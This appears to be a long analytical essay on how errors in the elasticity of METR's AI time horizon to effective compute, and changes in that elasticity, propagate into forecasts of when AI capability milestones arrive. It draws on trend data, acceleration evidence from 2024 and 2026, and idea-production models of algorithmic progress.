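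A straight plot is weaker evidence of a constant return than it looks when the models come from many years, because a falling return and faster algorithmic progress could together produce a straight line. The same problem affects the capability index that Ho and colleagues built without any information about dates or compute. The frontier on that index rose in a nearly straight line over time while compute grew exponentially, which is consistent with a constant return but also with other combinations of return and algorithmic progress.

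### Signs of a falling return

The points in the Llama and Qwen data level off at the top, and correcting for uneven ratios of data to parameters removes only part of the bend. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve in which the elasticity varies with compute:

**elasticity = β × C^ρ**

If ρ is zero, the curve is an ordinary power law. The estimated ρ is negative, which means returns fall. Adding ρ raised the share of variation explained from 0.949 to 0.972, eliminating about 45% of the variation that the straight line left unexplained. That is a noticeable improvement, though a flexible curve will always fit at least as well as a straight line.

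A steep decline in the elasticity is hard to believe because horizon growth has sped up. In the running example, effective compute grows 13.7-fold a year. If ρ is −0.05, as in the first column of the table, and the decline depends on effective compute, the elasticity would fall by 12% a year, or by more than half in six years. Horizon growth would then have slowed sharply unless algorithmic progress more than made up for the decline.

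The other evidence for a decline is the slope for Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the first and second Llama generations. Llama 3.1 also reaches much higher compute than its predecessors, so falling returns would be expected to lower its slope. But the slope rose between the first two generations, and Qwen 2.5, released around the same time as Llama 3.1, has a slope of 0.15. Each family has so few models that the difference could be noise.

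The Llama slope also doesn't independently confirm the levelling-off, because Whitfill and colleagues found the levelling-off in two model families, one of which was Llama 3.1. Anything peculiar to Meta's training recipe would affect both results. The evidence for decline is a modest bend in the data from one generation of models. That is enough to justify a forecast with falling returns as a sensitivity test, but not as the main case.

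### Why long horizons might get easier to extend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built its forecast around superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, gives the main reason for expecting this. An AI that can notice and recover from its own mistakes need not fail at any particular task length. As AIs approach this ability, each doubling should be easier than the one before.

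A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI makes mistakes at a steady rate, and a task fails at the first mistake the AI cannot recover from. The horizon is then inversely proportional to the share of mistakes that are unrecoverable. Cutting that share from 10% to 9% lengthens the horizon by 11%, cutting it from 2% to 1% doubles the horizon, and at zero the horizon is infinite. If each doubling of compute cut the share by one percentage point, the return per doubling would rise steeply.

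The same model can also give a constant return. If each doubling of compute removes 27% of the remaining fatal mistakes, the horizon grows as a power law with an elasticity of about 0.454 and never becomes infinite. So error recovery alone doesn't establish superexponential growth. The share of fatal mistakes must also reach zero at some finite level of ability, or at least fall faster and faster, whereas many error rates fall more slowly as they approach zero.

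A rising return would have large consequences. If the first doubling of the horizon takes 2.2 doublings of effective compute (an elasticity of 0.454) and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, then ten doublings of the horizon take 14 doublings of effective compute instead of 22, and the horizon becomes infinite by the time effective compute has doubled 22 times.

Early tests went against this kind of curve. METR compared three curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models. A commenter replied that the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* implied a horizon of four hours by the end of that year,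 almost ten times GPT-5's.

That shortfall counts against the curve's timing more than against the idea. The 50% horizon has grown faster since then, and Greenblatt now thinks progress is already well into the superexponential range on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt's agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large projects of this kind. On a harder AI research task that depended more on good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. These are one researcher's judgements of a handful of projects. Greenblatt puts the 50% horizon on the easily checked software tasks somewhere between a month and several years but thinks the 90% horizon is much shorter.

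Even clear superexponential growth in the horizon over time would not prove that the return to compute is rising. The horizon would also grow superexponentially if the elasticity stayed at 0.454 and algorithms improved faster each year. A forecaster who raises the elasticity in response to such growth may be mistaking faster algorithmic progress for a higher return to compute.

### The acceleration of 2024

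Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI found that growth in the best score sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.5. METR's figures show a similar change. Its long-run estimate is that time horizons double every 196 days, but under Time Horizon 1.1, its January 2026 revision, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for models since 2024.

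Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It took the data for each measure up to a certain date and fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, moved the date forward and repeated the test.

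The first three measures had clearly accelerated. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the most accurate predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data cannot show whether the pace changed once in 2024 or the return keeps rising.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. But the contrast fits an explanation based on RL, which works best where software can check the answer. RL started as a tiny share of training compute, and its early growth could have sped up progress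 on such tasks while the return to each kind of compute stayed the same.

In the running example, the trend alone is weak evidence of whether the return has changed. Training compute grows by 1.95 doublings a year and algorithmic efficiency by 1.83. For each observed pace, the table gives the algorithmic progress that would explain it if the elasticity stayed at 0.454, and the elasticity that would explain it if both inputs kept growing at their old rates.

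| Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon doublings per year | Efficiency gain per year needed at 0.454 | Elasticity needed with inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.71 | 3.5× | 0.45 |
| 131 days | 2.79 | 18× | 0.74 |
| 4 months | 3.00 | 25× | 0.79 |
| 89 days | 4.10 | 135× | 1.08 |

A doubling time of four months could mean that algorithmic efficiency now grows 25-fold a year, or that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by 73% instead of 37%. It could also reflect a smaller change in both, such as efficiency growing 7.4-fold a year and each doubling lengthening the horizon by 54% (an elasticity of 0.62).

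The last row helps rule out the extremes. Efficiency gains of 135-fold a year are far above any published central estimate for the frontier, and an elasticity of 1.08 is more than twice the estimate from model families. If the 89-day figure is right, it probably reflects several changes at once, or a burst of progress that one steady rate does not describe well.

Faster growth in compute cannot explain much of the speedup in horizon growth. At an elasticity of 0.454 and the old rate of algorithmic progress, training compute would have to grow 27-fold a year to double the horizon every four months. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. A dollar buys more computation each year, and spending covers more than training, but neither fact is enough to explain the difference.

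Controlled training runs with a recent recipe could distinguish between the two explanations. Ten times the compute should make the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the elasticity is 0.454, and 6.2 times as long if it is 0.79.

### A further change of pace in 2026

Progress appears to have sped up again, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually broad access to the company's internal data. Its main finding, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Almost all of that baseline period came after the 2024 acceleration, so the new speedup would be in addition to the earlier one.

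The answer depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models rules out that interpretation and puts the speed-up at about 1.9 times.

METR attributes most of the change to AI systems doing AI research. In the growth equation, this would speed up algorithmic progress without changing the conversion factor. Anthropic's figures make the explanation plausible. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR's explanation also cannot account for the acceleration of 2024,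 when AI led far less of the research.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through RL, so that the same research effort now yields a larger gain in the ECI. The larger gain could come from research producing more efficiency, from each efficiency gain adding more capability, or from both. Only the second change would alter the conversion factor, and Davidson's breakdown does not separate the two.

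The cause matters to Anthropic because of its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress has two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's work on research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Outsiders cannot check the attribution well. METR saw internal figures on training compute, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

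Google DeepMind reported steadier progress in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to additional compute and organizational investment. A constant factor predicts extra capability from extra compute, but one model with two suggested causes is weak evidence for it. The company's account has also shifted. In late November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major contributor to recent gains.

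The two companies' reports don't necessarily conflict. They use different indices and models, and AI may have taken over more of the research at one company than at the other. The return to compute may also differ, but nothing in either report requires it to.

### How tasks and scales can create a change

Some apparent changes in the return come from the measure. For the time horizon, the elasticity is a ratio:

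**horizon elasticity = ability gained per doubling of compute / difficulty added per doubling of task length**

METR's curves suggest a value for the denominator. If the horizon at 80% success is a fifth of the horizon at 50%, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. An elasticity of 0.454 then means that doubling compute adds about 0.27 to the log-odds. If doubling the length of very long tasks lowered the log-odds by only 0.3, the elasticity would rise to 0.9, even though doubling compute still added the same 0.27. The superexponential argument can be read as a prediction that this denominator shrinks as tasks get longer.

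Nguyen and Fithian found such a change in METR's data, where difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Frontier models crossed that range during 2023 and 2024, going from a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. But the flat stretch probably didn't cause the acceleration in METR's trend. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled each model's estimated ability without converting it into task length, the results almost matched the horizons from METR's usual type of fit. That fit assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, so it ignores the flat stretch and in effect tracks ability. The result also gives less reason to worry that a factor measured on weak models is too high, provided the horizons are calculated in METR's way.

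That reassurance does not extend to tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in METR's set. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that length. It could level off or rise more steeply, and a straight-line fit would not show which.

Changing the tasks can also alter the measured trend among models that have already been tested. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Mainly as a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With the running example's inputs, the elasticity needed to explain the trend rises from 0.58 to 0.74.

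There are also few tasks near the frontier. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to solve.

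Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in each task's length. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that changes every task's time by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would. The reanalysis could not test for the most likely error of this kind, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the trend would understate the horizon's growth.

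The kind of task makes the largest difference. Greenblatt estimates that horizons on easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thinks over 100 times as long is plausible. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep revising its work until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, Greenblatt thinks horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

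A twentyfold gap is 4.3 doublings. Suppose a forecaster measures one model on METR's suite and a model released two years later on easy-to-verify tasks, after effective compute has doubled 7.6 times. The change of tasks adds 0.57 to the measured elasticity and turns a true 0.454 into about 1.03. Nobody would switch tasks so openly, but a suite can drift in the same direction if its designers add long tasks that software can grade, which are the easiest long tasks to build. Drift towards tasks that require judgement would hide a real acceleration.

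Indices built from many benchmarks have a related weakness. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of capability. The ECI's units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, which is needed to tell whether progress is speeding up. Lewis adds that designers choose benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact common to the ECI and the time horizon.

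The warning applies more strongly to the ECI than to METR's trend. A changing pool of benchmarks can change the index's slope, but METR's recent estimates put the models on a common set of tasks. Both measures concentrate on work that software can check. The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis also matters. Lewis notes that, in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all earlier progress combined. On the logarithmic scale that defines the elasticity, that step does not stand out from the others.

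According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Greenblatt also thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than general skill at carrying out tasks.

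These results concern the level of performance more than its growth, so they do not yet give a separate elasticity for judgement. Cunningham and colleagues allow for one in their model, where the return to better algorithms can fall for broader, economically valuable work without falling for narrow skills such as optimizing code. Epoch AI's November tests show why the difference between narrow skills and broader work matters. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of an employee.

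## How does an error in the factor change a projected doubling time?

An error in the conversion factor can shorten a projected doubling time, lengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the forecaster got the rate of algorithmic progress and on what happens to compute growth.

In the running example, the time horizon doubles every 7 months, or 1.71 times a year, while training compute doubles 1.95 times a year. The table uses three elasticities: 0.454 from Llama and Qwen models, 0.62 from three generations of Llama, and a deliberately low 0.30. Each entry is a doubling time in months, calculated as 12 divided by the number of times the horizon doubles per year. That number is the elasticity times the sum of compute growth and algorithmic growth, both measured in doublings per year.

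| Algorithmic progress | Compute growth | Elasticity 0.30 | Elasticity 0.454 | Elasticity 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual estimate | Unchanged | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Measured independently at 3-fold a year | Unchanged | 11.3 months | 7.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Residual estimate, keeps its pace | Halves | 8.4 months | 9.4 months | 10.8 months |
| Residual estimate, halves with compute | Halves | 14.0 months | 14.0 months | 14.0 months |

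### Why the error sometimes cancels

In the top row, the forecaster infers algorithmic progress from the horizon trend as 1.71 / elasticity − 1.95 doublings a year. At an elasticity of 0.30, that is 3.76 doublings, or a 14-fold gain in efficiency. Adding compute growth back gives 1.71 / elasticity doublings of effective compute a year, and multiplying by the elasticity returns 1.71. An error of any size in the elasticity therefore doesn't change the forecast, which only extends the old trend.

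Economists know this result from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total number of units ever made. If production grows at a constant rate, an experience curve gives the same forecast as extrapolating cost over time. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested both methods on 51 products and technologies. The methods performed about equally well because production of most products had grown smoothly. The experience curve becomes useful for forecasting cost if production growth speeds up or slows down.

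### When the error passes through

A forecaster might instead use a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, such as 3-fold a year, or 1.58 doublings. Effective compute then grows by 3.53 doublings a year whatever the elasticity, and the number of horizon doublings a year is 3.53 times the elasticity. Errors in the elasticity therefore don't cancel out. An elasticity that is 10% too high makes the doubling time 9% too short, and one that is half the true value makes it twice as long.

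The third row returns to the residual estimate but halves compute growth, from 1.95 doublings a year to 0.975. Because the residual already reproduces the old trend, only the lost compute growth matters:

**new horizon growth = 1.71 − elasticity × 0.975**

A higher elasticity now means a longer doubling time. It implies that more of the past progress came from compute and less from algorithms, so progress slows more when compute growth slows. An elasticity that is 10% too high lengthens the doubling time by less than 4%, a smaller error than in the second row. The error grows with the size of the slowdown. If compute stopped growing, the three elasticities would give doubling times of 10.6, 14.5 and 23.7 months.

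The direction of the error depends on where the algorithmic rate comes from. If compute growth halves but the forecaster uses the independent 3-fold rate, the doubling times are 15.6, 10.3 and 7.6 months, the reverse of the order in the third row. Two people who agree that the elasticity is too high can therefore disagree about whether correcting it would make the forecast earlier or later.

The elasticity matters less in a compute slowdown if the horizon trend is faster, because compute then accounts for a smaller share of the progress under each elasticity. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. Halving compute growth lengthens that to 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5 months under the three elasticities.

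The bottom row assumes that algorithmic growth halves too, as Whitfill and colleagues expect if research depends on compute for experiments. The doubling time is then 14 months for any constant elasticity. When they allow for human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which gives a doubling time of 12.7 months. The elasticity cancels here as well, because it multiplies the contributions of both researchers and compute.

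### Drawing the factor and the algorithmic rate together

Forecasters who want a range instead of a single date usually run a simulation. They draw a value for each input from a probability distribution, calculate a forecast, and repeat this thousands of times. If the rate of algorithmic progress is a residual estimate, they need to draw it jointly with the elasticity, because a lower elasticity implies a higher residual rate.

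The table shows what happens if they do, assuming all inputs keep their past pace. Each column uses the residual rate that corresponds to one elasticity, and each row uses one elasticity for the forecast.

| Elasticity used in the forecast | Residual rate from 0.30 | Residual rate from 0.454 | Residual rate from 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.0 months | 10.6 months | 14.5 months |
| 0.454 | 4.6 months | 7.0 months | 9.6 months |
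| 0.62 | 3.4 months | 5.1 months | 7.0 months |

Only the diagonal entries reproduce the trend used to calculate the residual rates. The other six range from 3.4 to 14.5 months, entirely because they pair an elasticity with a residual rate calculated from a different one. A simulation that drew the two values independently would therefore show great uncertainty about a forecast that the elasticity does not affect.

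A forecaster should draw a horizon trend, an elasticity and a rate of compute growth, calculate the residual rate from those three, and use these four values together in the rest of the forecast. To get the interval for their residual rate, Whitfill and colleagues similarly resampled METR's data 10,000 times and paired each resample with an elasticity drawn from a normal distribution. The interval's upper limit is about four times as far from the central estimate as its lower limit. A forecaster who combined that upper limit, 37-fold a year, with an elasticity of 0.454 would get a doubling time of 3.7 months for a period in which the horizon actually doubled every seven months.

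A simulation can draw an independently measured rate separately, but the past trend is still evidence about which combinations are plausible. An elasticity of 0.30 with 3-fold algorithmic progress implies that the horizon should have doubled every 11.3 months between 2019 and 2025. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a 95% interval for the doubling time of 171 to 249 days, or 5.6 to 8.2 months. The 11.3 months is far above that interval, while an elasticity of 0.62 implies 5.5 months, just below it. A simulation should give little weight to draws that fit the past trend poorly. This would remove much of the spread in the second row of the first table, but only while compute kept growing at its past rate.

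The horizon trend also has errors. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) points out that METR fits its trend line as if each model's estimated horizon were exact. METR's interval partly accounts for this, because METR computes it by repeating the whole calculation on resampled tasks and runs. But resampling doesn't account for error from the choice of curve. When Nguyen and Fithian used a more flexible curve, the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

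Errors that affect only the newest models distort a residual estimate the most. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) concluded that most of the longest tasks probably take less time than listed, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One way of correcting for this lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, so if it applied only to the end of a three-year trend, it would lower horizon growth by about 0.17 doublings a year. Dividing by an elasticity of 0.454, the residual rate of algorithmic progress would fall by about 0.38 doublings a year.

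### Why the late dates stretch further

Suppose the estimated elasticity is equally likely to be 0.154 too high or 0.154 too low, and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a rate measured independently.

| Elasticity | Doubling time | Difference from the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 11.3 months | 3.8 months longer |
| 0.454 | 7.5 months | None |
| 0.608 | 5.6 months | 1.9 months shorter |

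The errors in the elasticity are the same size in both directions, but the doubling time rises twice as far as it falls. Doubling time in months is 12 divided by the number of doublings per year, and lowering a divisor changes the result more than raising it by the same amount. The difference is smaller when the uncertainty is smaller. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calculates a doubling time of 6.8 months for the 80% time horizon and inverts the limits on the slope to get limits of 6.0 and 7.8 months, which are 0.8 months below the estimate and 1.0 month above it.

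If a forecast uses a residual rate and compute growth halves, its late tail comes from elasticities that are too high. An elasticity that is 0.154 too high makes the projected doubling time 1.3 months longer, while one that is 0.154 too low makes it 1.0 months shorter.

Skew also makes the average forecast differ from the typical one. The three doubling times in the table average 8.1 months, but the middle one is 7.5. If the elasticity has a normal distribution, a few draws near zero can give doubling times of centuries and make the average meaningless, so the median is safer. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) similarly forecasts the median cost of a technology, because uncertainty about the trend makes the expected cost grow without limit in the distant future.

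Growth in compute and human labour is expected to slow in later years, which spreads the later part of a forecast over more time, according to a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. If a milestone is not reached while growth is fast, every remaining doubling takes longer.

### A milestone ten doublings away

Ten doublings multiply a time horizon by 1,024. They would raise a horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR considers reliable on its current tasks, to about 16,400 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. The table gives the time needed to reach that horizon.

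| Forecast | Elasticity 0.30 | Elasticity 0.454 | Elasticity 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual rate, inputs unchanged | 5.8 years | 5.8 years | 5.8 years |
| Independent 3-fold rate, compute unchanged | 9.4 years | 6.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Residual rate, compute growth halves | 7.0 years | 7.9 years | 9.0 years |
| Compute and algorithmic growth both halve | 11.7 years | 11.7 years | 11.7 years |

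An error in the doubling time is repeated with every doubling. In the second row, the doubling times for the lowest and highest elasticities differ by 5.8 months, which adds up to almost five years over ten doublings. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At a constant pace, that change alone would bring forward a milestone ten doublings away by 15 months.

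An error in the starting horizon shifts the projected date by the same amount however distant the milestone is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* compares this with an error in the doubling time, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. The milestone arrives 0.6 years later if the true starting horizon is half as long, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time is twice as long.

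*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares two definitions of an 80% horizon, one based on tasks of average difficulty for their length and the other on randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second gave horizons about ten times shorter, because the hardest tasks pull down the success rate. With a constant doubling time, switching to the second definition delayed both a one-month horizon and a 125-year horizon by 20 months. The tenfold gap is in doubt, since a statistician who works with METR used a similar method and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

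Those two milestones are about ten and a half doublings apart, so the same analysis shows how errors in the trend accumulate. Assuming a constant doubling time, Moss estimated that the 50%-success horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The one-month horizon is projected for September 2028, with an interval 14 months wide, and the 125-year horizon for July 2032, with an interval 28 months wide. Moss considers these intervals too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exact.

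When a forecast is for a fixed date instead of a fixed milestone, the error appears in the projected task horizon and grows exponentially with time. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability index three years ahead and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their interval for annual growth was 0.45 to 0.67 capability units. Over three years, the low and high growth rates produce a gap of 0.66 units, which converts to an 11-fold difference in task length and accounts for almost the whole range of the horizon forecast.

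Even a perfectly estimated trend leaves some uncertainty, because progress may be faster or slower than usual in any given year. Farmer and Lafond combined both sources of error in one formula:

**variance of forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of past data, and K² is the variance of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from future shocks, which partly offset one another. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which pushes every year's forecast in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond tested their approach by forecasting the past costs of 53 technologies, and got a better fit after allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be positively correlated.

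If we apply the formula roughly to METR's original six years of data, the two terms are about equal for a milestone ten doublings away (5.8 and 5.7). For a milestone twenty doublings away, the trend term is about twice the shock term (22.7 and 11.7). More data would therefore help distant forecasts most, as long as the old trend continued.

Lafond and colleagues extended the formula to forecasts based on an input. If growth in the input has been steady and then halves, the trend term for any given year falls to a quarter. But the milestone takes twice as long to reach, which multiplies the term by four, so its value at the milestone is unchanged. The shock term at the milestone doubles because there are twice as many years of shocks. Their model has only one input, so it corresponds to the case where algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, and it doesn't include errors from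 using an elasticity taken from other models.

### A wrong factor and a changing factor

This section has so far assumed a constant elasticity, even when the forecaster had the wrong value. A constant error either cancels or changes every doubling time by the same proportion, in which case forecasters should be able to detect it after one or two doublings. If the elasticity changes with scale, the error may be almost zero at first and very large later.

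The table starts from an elasticity of 0.454 and the running example's growth of 3.78 doublings of effective compute a year. The elasticity then falls or rises by about 3.5% with each doubling, the same rates as in the earlier comparison of falling and rising returns.

| Elasticity | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 7.3 months | 10.7 months | 25.6 months | 11.0 years |
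| Constant | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 5.8 years |
| Rising | 6.7 months | 5.2 months | 4.1 months | 4.3 years |

If the elasticity is falling, the first doubling takes only about 4% longer than it would with a constant elasticity, but the tenth takes more than three times as long. At that rate of decline, the horizon would never double more than 13 times, however much effective compute grew.

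When the elasticity changes, the errors in the first table also no longer cancel. A residual estimate makes the model match past growth but not future growth, even if compute and algorithms keep growing at the same pace. If growth in both inputs halves, a falling elasticity lengthens the time for ten doublings from 11.7 years to 22. Correcting the starting value isn't enough, because the forecaster also needs to know how fast the elasticity changes.

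Moss fitted four curves to METR's results, and they matched about equally well, so the existing data give little evidence about whether the doubling time will stay constant. Two of the curves allow growth to accelerate and reach the 125-year horizon in December 2029 and June 2030, more than two years earlier than a constant doubling time would. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches even one month. Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the initial assumption. All these curves track the horizon over time, so a bend in them could come from a change in algorithmic progress instead of a change in the elasticity.

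The accelerating curves also give wider and more lopsided intervals. For the December 2029 date, the interval extends 17 months earlier and 27 months later, compared with 13 and 15 months for the constant doubling time.

Some forecasting models include a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a simulation, each run should draw one rate of change for the elasticity, keep it, and recalculate the residual rate of algorithmic progress to match the past. If a run drew a new elasticity every year, high and low values would average out, hiding the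 possibility that the return keeps falling or keeps rising.

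## How much do published forecasts depend on the factor?

Few published forecasts depend heavily on the exact value of the conversion factor. Their dates shift much more when forecasters let the factor vary with scale or change how capable an AI must be to reach the milestone.

### A forecast in which the elasticity cancels

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of a compute slowdown on an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

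**yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research. β, which is above zero, measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

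**algorithmic growth = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute**

If efficiency falls behind this path, its growth rate rises until it catches up. While compute grows as fast as it does now, half of any gap closes in a matter of months. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, which gives

**horizon growth = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute**

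If the elasticity and λ/β are both constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The forecast then depends only on the past ratio between the two growth rates, which Whitfill and colleagues took from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. An elasticity of 0.3 or 0.6 would give the same dates as their 0.454, because a different λ/β would offset the change. For the forecast, they used the Llama and Qwen models only to check that the elasticity is roughly constant.

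The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at its 2029–30 rate. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. In this projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implies.

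A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the doublings they require come after it. Suppose compute growth falls to a third of its old rate, so that each later doubling of the horizon takes 21 months instead of 7. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it needs 2.3 more doublings to reach any given length. Those extra doublings all come after the slowdown, which therefore delays the 80% milestone by 2.7 years more than the 50% milestone.

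The forecasts depend far more on whether the elasticity is constant than on its value. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity fall as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They had re-estimated λ/β so that the curved version still matched OpenAI's past, so the extra five years come entirely from the extrapolation. The only evidence for the curve is the modest bend in the Llama and Qwen data. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling and an upper bound if they are rising.

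The elasticity does matter if a company changes how it divides its compute. In 2024, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If a company in that position raised the share to 40% without buying more chips, its training compute would quadruple and its experimental compute would fall by a third. The extra training compute would add two doublings of effective compute. With λ/β at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI, the loss of experimental compute would eventually leave algorithmic efficiency 0.56 doublings lower than it would otherwise have been. At an elasticity of 0.454, the net gain is worth 0.66 doublings of horizon, or 4.6 months of progress at the old pace, compared with 6.3 months at an elasticity of 0.62.

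### The objection from research labour

The proportional result assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research, although researchers and AI systems that do research also contribute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without additional compute. They say their forecast holds only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

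An appendix adds human labour to the equation and gives it about two-thirds of the weight in research. With OpenAI's staff growing about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

The two versions differ more in a severe slowdown. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually stop growing in the compute-only version. In the version with labour, it would keep growing at 14% of its old pace, doubling about every four years, if compute had been growing at the running example's rate before the stop.

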